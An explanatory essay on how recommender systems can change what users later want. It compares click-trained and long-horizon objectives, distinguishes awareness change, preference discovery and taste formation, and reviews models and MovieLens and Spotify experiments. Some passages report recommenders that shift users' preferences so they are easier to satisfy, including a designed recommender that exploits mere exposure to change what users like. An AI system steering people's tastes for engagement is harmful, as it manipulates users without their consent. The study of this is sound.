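# Preference change in recommender systems: how showing people unfamiliar content changes what they later want

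## How click-trained recommenders work and what "preference" means

A recommender is a system that chooses which items to show a user from a collection too large to browse. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, give the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage and Netflix as central examples. Companies mostly tune these systems to raise engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, plays or minutes. Such a recommender responds to what people want, but it can also affect what they want afterwards. Preference shift is any lasting change in what a user chooses or wants.

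Much of the worry about preference shift concerns political extremism or compulsive use, but there are milder cases. Suppose an audio app's home screen shows a listener a history podcast they have never heard of, with several hundred episodes. The listener tries an episode, likes it, and spends the winter working through the rest. They wanted none of these episodes in the autumn but want dozens by January, though nobody lied to them or pressured them. An introduction is showing a user an item from a creator, series or genre that is new to them. The back catalogue is the set of existing episodes that a new fan can go on to hear.

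### From logged clicks to a ranking

*A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) reviews 228 papers whose methods companies had tested on live users. It separates recommenders aimed at purchases from those aimed at consumption of news, video or music, which are usually judged by clicks and time spent. Industrial systems often work in stages, because running an elaborate model over millions of items at every visit would take too long. A fast first stage cuts the collection down, and slower models rank what remains. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a Spotify podcast recommender whose first stage narrows tens of thousands of shows to about a hundred for each user.

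Spotify's standard method for choosing the podcast in its home-screen banner is an example of click training. Each past recommendation is one row of data with four entries: a vector for the podcast, a vector for the user's tastes, the context (such as the time of day), and a 1 or a 0 for whether the user clicked and listened. The vectors are lists of numbers that a model has learned from earlier behaviour, so that a user's vector and a show's vector match well when people with those tastes tend to play that show. A neural network takes the first three entries and outputs the probability *p* that the fourth is 1.

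Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, the cross-entropy loss. If *p* is the predicted probability that the user listens, the penalty for a row is −log *p* if the user listened and −log(1 − *p*) if not. A prediction of 10% gives a penalty of about 2.3 if the user listened and about 0.1 if not. Over many rows, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. To make a recommendation, the system computes *p* for every eligible show and picks the show with the highest value. If there is room for several shows, it lists them in descending order of *p*.

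The user's response to that pick becomes a new row in the next round of training. Mahajan, an engineer at Meta, notes in the talk *Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2023) that the training data come from content the system itself has shown. An earlier talk with the same title (2022) describes the result as a strong feedback loop in which popular items get more and more exposure, new and obscure ones stay undiscovered, and users keep getting what they already know. If the app has never shown our listener the history podcast, the log has no record of how this person responds to it, so the model can only extrapolate from other people's rows.

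### Training for the next click and training for later ones

Write *s* for everything on record about a user at visit *t*, *a* for the item shown, and *c* for the number of clicks at a visit. Myopic training rewards only the response to the present recommendation, so the recommender looks for the item with the largest expected immediate click:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,c_t \mid s_t, a\,]$$

For a yes-or-no click this is simply the probability *p* of the previous section. Long-horizon training also rewards a recommendation for the engagement that follows later, and the quantity to maximise becomes a discounted sum:

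$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,c_{t+k}\;\Big|\;s_t,a\Big]$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later clicks count. At γ = 0 only the first term remains, and the formula reduces to the myopic one. Maystre and colleagues interpret γ as the chance that a user stays on the service from one day to the next. If the chance of leaving, 1 − γ, is the same every day, discounting expected rewards by γ is equivalent to adding them up over the user's remaining time on the service. Their expectation also assumes that the rest of the app keeps recommending as before. This matters for introductions, since a first episode leads to more listening partly because the app recommends the show again later.

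A system's horizon depends heavily on γ and is roughly 1/(1 − γ). Among the earlier systems that Maystre and colleagues review, one for news used a γ of 0.4 and one for products used 0.9. A click ten recommendations later counts for about 0.01% of an immediate one in the news system and about 35% in the product system. For podcasts, a γ of 59/60 would give a horizon of 60 days. The Spotify team used a simpler measure, the undiscounted number of days within a 60-day window on which the user returned to the show. So "long-horizon" covers methods that look ahead anywhere from a few recommendations to two months, and only those with the longer horizon could give an introduction much credit for a winter of history episodes.

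Myopic training is the norm, or at least was when the Spotify paper appeared. According to that paper, companies almost invariably train recommenders on short-term metrics. A myopic recommender can still introduce our listener to the podcast if the predicted chance of a first click is high enough. It can also follow the new interest afterwards, because the listener's later clicks enter the log like any others. But the myopic formula gives the first recommendation no credit for those later clicks, so a recommender can cause a preference shift without having been rewarded for it in training.

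### Two activities called exploration

A recommender that always shows the item with the highest predicted click rate gathers little evidence about the items it ranks low. Engineers therefore make it show some items whose appeal is uncertain so that it can learn from the response, a practice called system exploration. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) describes a platform with billions of users that reserves one slot on the page for items that are recent or have had few positive responses, while the ordinary recommender fills the other slots. Once a new item has collected some responses in the reserved slot, the ordinary recommender can show it in the others.

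User exploration means a person trying content outside what they already know, though research papers use the term in different ways. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) uses it in roughly this sense. In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021), Chen, Wang and colleagues use it to mean the recommender exploring on the user's behalf, by showing items that might reveal a new interest. One of their methods multiplies the training reward when a user responds well to an item from a topic absent from that user's history. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) also uses "exploration" for novelty that the system pushes, and looks for the point at which more of it stops helping the user.

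An item can be new to the recommender but familiar to the user, or the other way round. The reserved slot might hold this morning's episode of a show the user has followed for years. The history podcast is the opposite case. Our listener has never heard of it, but the recommender has plenty of evidence about it from what thousands of other listeners did after the first episode. How this particular listener will respond is still uncertain, but recommending something very unfamiliar to a user can carry fairly little risk for the system.

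### What a user chooses, expects to like and would enjoy

"Preference" has at least three meanings in this literature: what a user chooses, what they expect to like, and what they would enjoy if they tried it. All three differ for the podcast listener before they are introduced to the show. They choose other shows, have no expectation about this one, and would enjoy it a great deal.

Economists call a preference that an observer infers from a person's actions a "revealed preference". *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) contrasts this with a "stated preference", which the person reports when asked. Stated preferences can concern any of the three things above, so asking people does not by itself establish which meaning of "preference" applies.

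Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024), in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, separate the meanings in a small model of choice. User *i* would get some value $x_{i,n}$ from consuming item *n*, but does not know it in advance and holds beliefs $p_i$ about it. The user then chooses the item with the highest expected utility:

$$\arg\max_{n}\;\mathbb{E}_{p_i}[\,u_i(x_{i,n})\,]$$

Here $x_{i,n}$ corresponds to enjoyment, the expectation to expected liking, and the top-ranked item to choice. Two people who would enjoy a film equally may choose differently because their beliefs differ. A recommendation acts on those beliefs, and it doesn't help a user who would have made the same choice without it, even if the system predicted their enjoyment accurately. In the model, every user has beliefs about every item, which is more realistic for a film they have heard of than for a podcast they haven't. Learning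 that an option exists is different from learning how much one likes it or coming to like it more.

Expected liking is closely related to enjoyment, and *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence of how closely. It analyses answers from members of MovieLens, a film-rating site that asked them between March 2023 and May 2024 how they thought they would rate films they had not seen. Members ignored 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts but supplied 26,020 expectations, and in 551 cases the member rated the film at least a day later. In those cases, expectations correlated 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for the recommenders that the researchers trained for comparison.

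People evidently know things about their own taste that the rating data don't include. Their expectations were off by 0.61 stars on average, on a scale from half a star to five, so an expectation is a decent but imperfect forecast of enjoyment. Some of that error is probably noise, since the same person may rate the same film differently on another day. The 551 cases are 2% of the expectations and not a random sample, because people tend to watch what they expect to like. The study therefore doesn't measure how well they would have predicted their reactions to the films they skipped.

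What people choose can differ even more from what they enjoy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may want a refill, or may have hoped the bowl would go away, in which case refilling it makes things worse. In the paper's model, each item has one value to a user's impulsive self and another to their reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. If users had no impulsive self, longer sessions would mean happier users. Because they do, a session can get longer either because the content has improved or because impulse governs more of the decisions, and a platform can't tell which from session length alone. The result is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often platforms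 wrongly take longer sessions as a sign of happier users. The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones, which is a judgement about which self's preferences should count.

A click log records choice but neither of the other two. In the model in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021), the system observes whether the user accepts an item, but only the user learns how good it was. Even as a record of choice, the log is limited. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined six months of data from a news app that recorded when someone opened an article, but not how long they read or whether they finished. The recommendation log showed which articles the system had made available on a given day, but not whether the user had seen them. Spotify's test of its podcast recommender counted a listen only after 30 seconds, which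 rules out accidental taps but is weak evidence of pleasure. Coming back for forty more episodes is much better evidence, but it is still a series of choices, like those made by the guest with the chips.

Missing clicks are harder to interpret than clicks. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines revealed preferences as choices among the options people notice, and contrasts them with the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Our listener has no clicks on the history podcast, but the record would look the same if they had known about the show for years and found it dull. Aridor and colleagues make a similar point in favour of asking people directly, since their answers can show whether they avoid a kind of film because they are uncertain about it or because they know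 they dislike it.

### Russell's claim and the other route

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that algorithms built to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears, learn to change their users. In a passage quoted in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (Freitas-Groff, 2021), he says such an algorithm will "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply present items the user likes to click on. It does so, he argues, because more predictable users can be shown items they are likely to click. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this way, and names the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

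A click-trained recommender benefits when it can easily find something a user will click. Predictability cannot be quite the right target, because a user who reliably ignores everything is very predictable but produces no clicks. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), a later paper by Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, comes closer to this. It describes an incentive to shift preferences "so they are easier to satisfy" and attributes it to long-horizon training. The long horizon matters because, in the myopic formula, a user who will be easier to please tomorrow adds nothing to today's score.

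Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but doubted that existing ones did, because making people more predictable seemed hard and would probably gain little compared with showing them what they already wanted to click. In the same post, Freitas-Groff mentioned an easier way to get later clicks. Introducing someone to a new YouTube channel may lead that person to click on its other videos, so an algorithm can gain clicks by introducing people to channels they will go on to watch a lot. Freitas-Groff did not count this as changing preferences, because Russell seemed to mean a change in what people want while their information stays the same.

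The history podcast takes this route. It increases the number of items the listener will click on, without necessarily making the listener more extreme or even more predictable. Someone who listens to football and comedy and then adds medieval history may well be harder to predict than before. Introducing the podcast has clearly changed the listener's preferences in the first sense, since the listener now chooses episodes they never chose before. It has also changed them in the second sense, by creating an expectation where there was none. In the third sense it may have changed nothing, if the listener would have enjoyed the podcast just as much a year earlier.

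## Three ways an unfamiliar item can change later choices

By January the listener plays the history podcast most evenings, and no one can tell why from the click log. They may only have needed to hear that the show existed. They may have found out by listening how well medieval history suits them. Or weeks of listening may have given them a taste for it that they did not have in the autumn.

### One choice model, three changes

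The choice model that Aridor and colleagues use can separate these possibilities once it allows for items the user has never heard of. Let *K* be the set of options a user knows about, $m_n$ the enjoyment they expect from option *n*, and $x_n$ the enjoyment it would in fact give them. The user chooses

$$\arg\max_{n\in K}\; m_n$$

Actual enjoyment does not appear in the formula. It affects choice only by shaping what the user expects.

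Awareness change adds an option to *K*. The user forms a first expectation of the new option, while their expectations of the old ones and their enjoyment of everything stay the same. Preference discovery changes $m_n$ when the user tries the option and learns how much they like it, but $x_n$ stays the same. Taste formation changes $x_n$ itself, because exposure alters how much the user would enjoy the option even if their information stays fixed.

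Suppose the listener scores shows out of ten. They expect 7 from their comedy show and get 7. The history podcast would give them 9, but it isn't in *K*, so they play comedy. If the podcast's title and artwork lead them to expect 7.5, learning that it exists is enough to change their choice. If the title leads them to expect 5, they will still choose comedy, and they would have to try the podcast to discover that it gives them 9. Suppose instead that the podcast would have given them only 6 in October, but gives them 9 in January because they have got used to the presenter's slow delivery and can tell the kings apart. Then neither the title nor a trial in October would have made it their favourite.

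Decision theorists have often left out changes in awareness. According to *Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, most models of rational action define all possible actions in advance and let preferences change only when beliefs do. Their own model also lets preferences change when someone discovers a possibility they had not foreseen. Introducing a listener to an unfamiliar podcast is an everyday example, since the listener had no low opinion of it to revise.

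### Telling the changes apart

An experimenter could separate the three by giving a comparison group something other than the recommendation and then watching what everyone chooses.

| Change | What the comparison group gets | Result that points to this change |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness change | The name of the show and nothing more | They take it up as often as users who got the recommendation |
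| Preference discovery | An accurate description, or a free episode | The name alone does little, but the description or trial closes the gap |
| Taste formation | The same information with less exposure | Users with more exposure enjoy the show more |

A free episode does not cleanly separate learning about a show from coming to like it through exposure, because it provides both. An accurate description avoids that problem, but no description fully conveys what an hour with a particular presenter is like. The direction of the change can help distinguish the two effects. If people's expectations are right on average, some too high and some too low, then making a random group try the show should raise some expectations and lower others, with little change in the average. If exposure itself builds liking, ratings should rise even among people who expected too much. Experimenters can also hold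 information nearly constant by replaying familiar material, which teaches the listener very little.

These changes often happen together, so an experiment would need to estimate how much each contributes. It would also need a comparison group that is shown no unfamiliar items, because people's preferences change on their own. A listener who was tired of football by November, for example, might have taken up almost any other subject. *Novelty Learning via Collaborative Proximity Filtering* (2016) presents a recommender built to track such spontaneous changes, including a liking for change itself.

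### Freitas-Groff's objection

The objection that Freitas-Groff raised in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Introducing someone to a channel they have not met can make them more likely to click its later videos.
2. The introduction does this by giving them information.
3. To change someone's preferences is to change what they want while their environment, including their information, stays the same.
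4. So the introduction raises later clicks without changing preferences.

The first premise is plausible. The third is about something narrower than preference shift, so someone who accepts the whole argument can still agree that the podcast caused a preference shift. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is true of awareness change and, if facts about one's own tastes count as information, also of preference discovery. It is false of taste formation, and the argument includes no reason to think that exposure to a channel never forms tastes.

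Economists made a bolder version of this argument decades earlier. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed explaining behaviour without ever appealing to a change in tastes. One of their examples is the old observation that the more good music people hear, the more they want. In their account what people want is music "appreciation", *M*, which they produce from listening time *t* and skill *S*:

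$$M = M(t, S)$$

Past listening adds to *S*, so each hour yields more appreciation. If skill doubles the yield, a unit of appreciation takes half as much time, and people consume more of it for the same reason that they buy more of anything that gets cheaper. Their taste for appreciation has not changed. Whether they also spend more time listening, which is what a recommender trained on minutes would record, depends on how much more appreciation they consume.

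Stigler and Becker treated advertising similarly. A person who doesn't know whether some berries are poisonous cannot use them as food, and an advertisement raises a product's value by adding to buyers' knowledge, "real or fancied". The account therefore covers misleading advertisements as well. It would also cover the podcast banner.

In the choice model above, the trained music listener is a case of taste formation, because an hour of the same music now gives more enjoyment than it used to. Stigler and Becker would say that the listener's tastes stayed constant and skill grew. Much of this disagreement is about what the word "taste" should cover. They presented constant tastes as a choice of method, to be judged by how useful its explanations are, and said that the thesis cannot be proved directly. Their paper shows that one can describe a great many changes without mentioning tastes, but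 it does not show that tastes stay constant.

### The reply that the line is thin

In the discussion under the post, Ozzie Gooen argued that news organisations already change people's preferences, so an algorithm that sends people to them will do so too. Freitas-Groff answered that the evidence was mostly anecdotal and that the media might only be supplying information or misinformation. Gooen replied that the difference between preferences and information "seems like a thin line to me", and asked on which side a division over abortion would fall. Gooen used the term preference modification for ordinary cases, such as a person who was not an intense anarcho-capitalist watching a lot of the videos and becoming attached to the movement.

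Freitas-Groff's second doubt was about the amount of exposure needed. News channels probably affect people through prolonged exposure, so to have that effect an algorithm must either recommend such videos repeatedly or recommend one that leads someone to watch very many. If it recommends them repeatedly, the clicks on those recommendations should matter far more to its score than any later change in the viewer. Freitas-Groff thought it unlikely that one video would lead to very many others, but the post's example of a new channel roughly fits this description, as does the podcast with several hundred episodes. Gooen found prolonged exposure easy to believe, given how long people spend on YouTube and how often it recommends the same clusters of videos.

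The thin-line reply is stronger in some cases than in others. For example, a listener may acquire a taste for free jazz, disliking it in the first month and loving it by the sixth. *Demand*, a handbook chapter on the economics of culture, gives two explanations for this kind of change: people build up a capacity to enjoy the music, as Stigler and Becker held, or they learn by consuming. The chapter also cites Italian survey data in which people who take part in musical activities listen to all kinds of music, while non-musicians mostly keep to popular music. That pattern fits both explanations, as well as the possibility that people with broad tastes are the ones who take up an instrument.

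The information test does better. A beginner could learn every fact about free jazz, including that people like them usually come to love it, and still not enjoy tonight's record. They don't lack information, so this is taste formation, and the second premise of the objection fails. A defender of the objection could reply that the listener was really choosing "six months of free jazz", which always had the same high value, and that they have now discovered this. But that reply would make every change of taste a discovery. A recommender picks one record at a time, and how much this listener enjoys one record has changed.

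A serial with cliffhangers is harder to classify. Episode one ends with a body in the library, and the viewer clicks on episode two, which they already knew existed, because they now have a question they want answered. A written summary of episode one might produce some of the same curiosity, and a spoiler might remove it, which would suggest that the choice changed because of information. But the writers ended the episode there to create a want, so it is odd to conclude that the viewer's wants haven't changed. The viewer may also click without expecting to enjoy the next episode much, like the party guest with the potato chips in Kleinberg and colleagues' example. Then the choice has changed even though *K*, *m* and *x* have not. The model cannot represent such a click, because in it people choose what they expect to enjoy most.

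Gooen's point applies most strongly to a political channel that changes its viewer's outlook. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) compares three accounts of how preferences change. In the most restrictive, only the agent's information changes. The second also allows changes in prior beliefs, and the most general also allows changes in fundamental desires. A political channel could cause all three kinds of change. It passes on claims, some of them false. It can also teach viewers whom to trust, which affects how they judge every later claim, and it can make them care more about some outcomes than they used to.

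Researchers could correct the channel's false claims and see how much of a viewer's new outlook survives. If much of it does, those claims don't fully explain the change. But a viewer who has learned to distrust the person making the corrections will ignore them, so the result would not show whether the viewer's trust or values had changed. People also disagree about whether a moral conviction, such as one about abortion, is a belief or a preference, and no experiment on viewers can settle that. Some exposure also changes people while telling them almost nothing new. For example, a person who has known for years how slaughterhouses work may stop wanting meat after watching a film of one.

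Freitas-Groff's objection therefore holds for the history podcast as long as the listener is learning that the show exists and what it is like, but not if listening makes the show more enjoyable. Freitas-Groff also sketched an experiment in which one group uses a recommender, another does not, and both then enter the same environment to test whether the first group has become more predictable. As Freitas-Groff noted, this does not account for what the first group learns from the recommender. Giving the second group the names and accurate descriptions of everything the recommender showed would remove much of this problem.

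### A model of preference discovery

Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, work out what happens when tastes stay fixed and people learn them by consuming. Their consumer receives a bundle of goods at each date *t*. The list $\mathbf{x}_t$ gives the amount of each good in the bundle (it is unrelated to the enjoyment $x_n$ above), and the bundle yields utility

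$$u_t=\alpha+\mathbf{x}_t'\beta+\varepsilon_t$$

Here β lists the true value of each good to this consumer, α is a known baseline level of utility, and ε is random noise. The consumer doesn't know β and estimates it from their own history, as a statistician would by least-squares regression. When a new bundle turns out better or worse than expected, the gap $\Delta u_t$ is a "consumption surprise", and the consumer revises the estimate in proportion:

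$$\hat\beta_t=\hat\beta_{t-1}+\omega_t\,\Delta u_t$$

For a good that the consumer always has by itself, the weight ω is 1/(*k* + 1) after *k* earlier tries, so the estimate is a running average. If a listener rates a show at 6 after one episode and then gets 9 from the second, the estimate rises to 7.5. After 99 episodes, the same 3-point surprise would raise it by only 0.03.

Bundles complicate learning because the consumer has to work out how much each part contributed. One of the paper's examples has four goods, which could be four podcast presenters. Each has done one solo episode. Presenters 1 and 2 have also done one together, as have 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. Presenter 1 then does another solo episode, and it is one point better than expected. The listener's estimate of presenter 1 rises by 0.38. The estimate of presenter 2 falls by 0.15, because the listener now credits presenter 1 with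 more of what was good about their joint episode. The estimate of presenter 3 then rises by 0.06 and that of presenter 4 falls by 0.03, although neither has appeared with presenter 1.

Della Lena and colleagues illustrated this with data on 680 films, treating the films as bundles drawn from 121 actors and using box-office earnings as a proxy for the audience's utility. When Cate Blanchett appeared in *Thor: Ragnarok*, the estimated utility of Robert Downey Jr. and Leonardo DiCaprio fell and that of Samuel L. Jackson rose, though none of the three was listed for that film in the data. They present this as a demonstration of the updating rule, not as evidence that audiences follow it.

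Someone who controls the bundles can control how fast the consumer learns. With *n* goods, *t* experiences of equal size and noise of variance σ², the expected total squared error in the estimates cannot fall below

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{t}$$

A provider reaches this minimum by offering each good alone and equally often. Doubling the number of goods therefore requires four times as many experiences to keep the total error the same. The history podcast is close to the best case for learning because the listener hears it by itself.

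A provider needs to know more to stop the learning. Suppose it knows that a consumer overrates comedy by 0.2 and underrates history by 0.2. A bundle of half comedy and half history is exactly as good as the consumer expects, so on average their estimates don't change, however many such bundles they consume. If the provider adds a little more history, the bundle is slightly better than expected. The consumer can't tell which genre made it better and may raise both estimates, overrating comedy even more.

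A provider who knows nothing about the consumer's errors can still speed up learning by using the record of which goods have appeared together. In the four-presenter example, the listener has about 4.4 times as much information about the most familiar combination of presenters as about the least familiar one. The listener learns little from another bundle of the most familiar kind, which raises that ratio to 5.4, while another of the least familiar kind lowers it to 2.8. The ideal bundle may contain negative amounts of some goods, which a recommender cannot supply, so it would have to approximate that bundle by favouring goods that have seldom appeared with the others. Della Lena and colleagues liken Netflix's "Top 10" lists to the familiar bundles that slow learning, and Spotify's "Discover Weekly" playlist to the unfamiliar ones that speed it up.

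Which of these a provider prefers depends on what it can sell afterwards. In the paper's main application, a monopolist sells in two periods, charges whatever the consumer thinks the bundle is worth, and cares mostly about the second period. Suppose the consumer thinks their favourite good is worth 6 more than it costs to supply, while the true margin on another good is 9. The monopolist first offers a bundle that teaches the consumer about the better good, then sells that good. If no good has a true margin above 5, the monopolist does better by letting the consumer keep overestimating their favourite. A monopolist who knows neither the consumer's tastes nor their errors, and must offer the same bundle throughout, chooses the unfamiliar bundle if it expects the consumer to be pleasantly surprised and the popular one if it expects them to be disappointed.

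These results apply only loosely to a click-trained recommender, because it sets no prices. They do suggest that the recommender has most to gain from helping a listener learn when the listener underrates something they would play a great deal. The model also assumes that awareness change has already happened. In its main version, the consumer already has enough experience to estimate the value of every good, but our listener in October had no experience of the podcast.

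### Models in which tastes themselves change

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) model how recommendations change a user's tastes. They represent the user's preferences at time *t* by a list of numbers $\pi_t$ and each item by a list *v*. The user's rating of an item is the match between the two lists (their inner product) plus some noise. They then give a rule for how $\pi_t$ changes under each of three effects known from psychology.

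Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Its rule moves the user a fixed fraction γ of the way towards whatever the recommender showed:

$$\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t=\gamma\,(v_t-\pi_t)$$

With γ at 0.1, ten showings of the same item close about 65% of the gap. Preferences move towards the item whatever the user's starting opinion, so a user who dislikes sport drifts towards sport if the recommender keeps showing it. In the simulations, a recommender that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating ended up repeating one item endlessly, and the user's preferences came to match it. Users who were shown random items ended up with no strong preferences.

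Operant conditioning makes people repeat what has rewarded them. In this model, the user's preferences move towards an item that was better than their recent average and away from one that was worse. The bigger this difference, or surprise, the further they move. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which looks like a mistake because the surrounding text describes the rule as given here.) This produces cycles of enthusiasm and boredom. A pleasant surprise strengthens the preference, so the recommender shows the item again and the user likes it even more. Eventually the user's expectations rise to match, a slightly disappointing experience starts a decline, and the user loses interest until something else pleases them. Curmei and colleagues found no report of such cycles in the psychological literature. They treat the cycles as a prediction to check against data from a working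 recommender, and possibly as a sign that the formula is wrong.

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of any change in happiness over time. Its rule pulls the user back towards a fixed resting point $\pi$ regardless of what the recommender shows:

$$\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t=\gamma\,(\pi-\pi_t)$$

When adaptation is combined with mere exposure, a new taste fades after the recommendations stop. With strengths of 0.1 for exposure and 0.01 for adaptation, values that appear in the simulations, a user who is shown one item over and over settles about 91% of the way from their resting point to that item. If the recommender then stops showing it, half of the acquired taste is gone after 69 rounds. Something a user has discovered about a fixed taste need not fade like this, though they may forget it. A researcher could therefore get some evidence of which change occurred by stopping the recommendations and seeing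 whether the taste fades.

Curmei and colleagues also built a recommender that exploits mere exposure. It offers only items that lie in the direction the user's estimated preferences have just moved, which keeps those preferences moving. It did worse than a standard method that balances high ratings against variety when users' tastes were fixed. When tastes could change, it beat that method on both average rating and variety by changing what users liked, as it was designed to. A company that tracked only those two measures would see an improvement.

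Mere exposure has plenty of laboratory evidence behind it, but much of that evidence comes from meaningless stimuli, such as characters in a script the subjects cannot read. Curmei and colleagues did not fit their rules to data from any recommender. It would also be hard to tell the rules apart from preference discovery using data mainly from people who end up liking what they see, because their ratings rise either way. People who try a show and find it worse than they expected are more informative. Their ratings should fall under preference discovery or conditioning, but under mere exposure further episodes should still raise them. Conditioning is the closest of the three rules to discovery because surprise drives both, but someone learning a fixed taste should be surprised less and less, while conditioning predicts recurring swings.

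None of these rules specifically describes a person's introduction to an item. Curmei and colleagues do not separate seeing an item from consuming it, and the users in their models already have preferences about content they have never seen. In these models, a podcast that a listener has never heard of has a rating like any other item.

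## What experiments found when users were shown unfamiliar content

Several research groups have shown people unfamiliar films, music, books or videos and followed them for up to six months. Nearly all the groups recorded some change in behaviour or attitude, but they can rarely tell from their data whether the change was awareness change, preference discovery or taste formation. On a working platform, the recommender may also have changed instead of the person.

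### Naming a film and recommending it

An experiment on the film-rating site MovieLens comes closest to isolating awareness change. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, followed 1,006 users for six months in 2021. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them at random into three sets of 250, matched on predicted rating. Films in the control set appeared in neither the site's "top picks" nor the researchers' surveys. Films in the exposure-only set could appear in the surveys, where users saw a film's title and poster and reported what rating they expected to give it and how sure they were. Films in the recommendation set could appear in the surveys and also among the top picks on the home page, with a predicted rating and a link to a details page.

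MovieLens doesn't stream films, so users watched them elsewhere and reported what they had watched. When at least one of three matched films had appeared in a survey or among the top picks, users watched about 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the exposure-only films and 3.2% of those in the recommendation set. Seeing a title and poster therefore added 0.2 percentage points, and recommendation added another 1.8.

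Those figures use the stricter of two measures, which counted a viewing only if there was some evidence that it was recent. When any new rating counts as a viewing, the survey alone adds 1.1 points and recommendation adds a further 1.3. Part of the discrepancy is probably an artefact of the survey, which asked people to rate any film they said they had already seen, so some new ratings may reflect old viewings.

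Awareness seems to matter little in this experiment, but the result may understate its importance for something like the history podcast. Every participant had rated more than 100 films, and many had presumably heard of the titles in the survey, in which case they learned nothing new from seeing a poster. Participants reported whether they had watched each film, but not whether they knew of it. The recommended films also had an extra place on the home page, so some of the 1.8 points may come from more frequent reminders.

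Recommending a film made users more likely to look for information about it. Users opened the details page for about 1.2% of control films, and recommendation raised that by 4.5 percentage points, while the survey alone made no difference. The direct evidence that recommendation changed beliefs is weaker. On average, it did not make users more certain about a film or bring their expectations closer to the site's prediction. It had some effect on users who started out very uncertain. For the most uncertain, the estimates imply that uncertainty fell by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and that expectations moved about 0.06 stars closer to the prediction.

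These shifts look too small to explain why viewing more than doubled. Aridor and colleagues call their test conservative because they could ask about expectations only for films that people had not yet watched. The comparison therefore left out anyone whom a recommendation had persuaded to watch a film straight away. A later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024), again concludes that information matters more than bringing a film to people's attention, particularly for less experienced consumers. The experiment is strong evidence that a recommendation does more than make people aware of a film, but the evidence that it works by changing beliefs is weaker.

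The study also found that users became less uncertain about similar films after watching a film, but not after only seeing it recommended. This fits preference discovery, since people learned about their tastes by watching. The experiment was not designed to detect taste formation. It compared three sets of films for each user, so if someone came to enjoy a whole genre more, viewing would rise in all three sets and the differences between them would not show the change.

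### Displayed ratings as anchors

Each top pick on MovieLens came with a predicted rating. If a user's expectation moves towards that rating, the user may have learned something from it, or it may have acted as an anchor, pulling the user's judgement towards it whether or not it was informative. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, cite work by Adomavicius and co-authors on how recommendations can manipulate the ratings people give. In those laboratory experiments, researchers showed participants artificially high or low predicted ratings for television shows or jokes. The participants' own ratings, given after watching or reading, moved towards the predicted ones.

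People learn nothing about their own tastes from an arbitrary predicted rating, so its effect on their own ratings is not preference discovery. If a high predicted rating made people enjoy the show more, that would be taste formation. But the predicted rating might change only how people use the scale, not how much they enjoy the show, and ratings alone can't show which happened. Experimenters who use ratings to measure enjoyment should therefore hide predicted ratings from participants. Aridor and colleagues left them out of their surveys, although users could still see them on the home page.

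### Weeks of an unfamiliar genre

Tastes probably take more than one recommendation to form, and the longest attempts to observe this with recommenders involve music. In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) asked Spotify users to choose a new genre from a list of thirteen, with the genres furthest from their current listening at the top. Over six weeks, 338 people completed at least two sessions and 251 completed all four. Each was randomly assigned a starting playlist that was either mostly typical of the genre or mostly tailored to their existing taste. From the second session, they could adjust that balance with a slider and save a new playlist to their account.

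People who started with typical songs set the slider further from their own tastes in the second session, by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference faded afterwards. To measure preference shift, Liang and Willemsen compared each person's most-played Spotify tracks with the chosen genre on four audio features: energy, positivity, danceability and acousticness. The average distance fell by 0.034 over the six weeks (p < .001), a small change given that starting distances ranged from roughly 0 to 1. The drop was larger for people who had started with the typical playlist.

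The study had no control group without the tool, and Liang and Willemsen say they cannot tell whether the tool or something else caused the change. Participants also had the playlists in their Spotify accounts and instructions to listen to them, so some of the shift in their most-played tracks may be the assigned listening. Consistent with this, people who used Spotify every day shifted less, because their other listening diluted the effect of the playlists. Awareness change, preference discovery, taste formation or mere compliance with the instructions could have produced the observed change in what people played.

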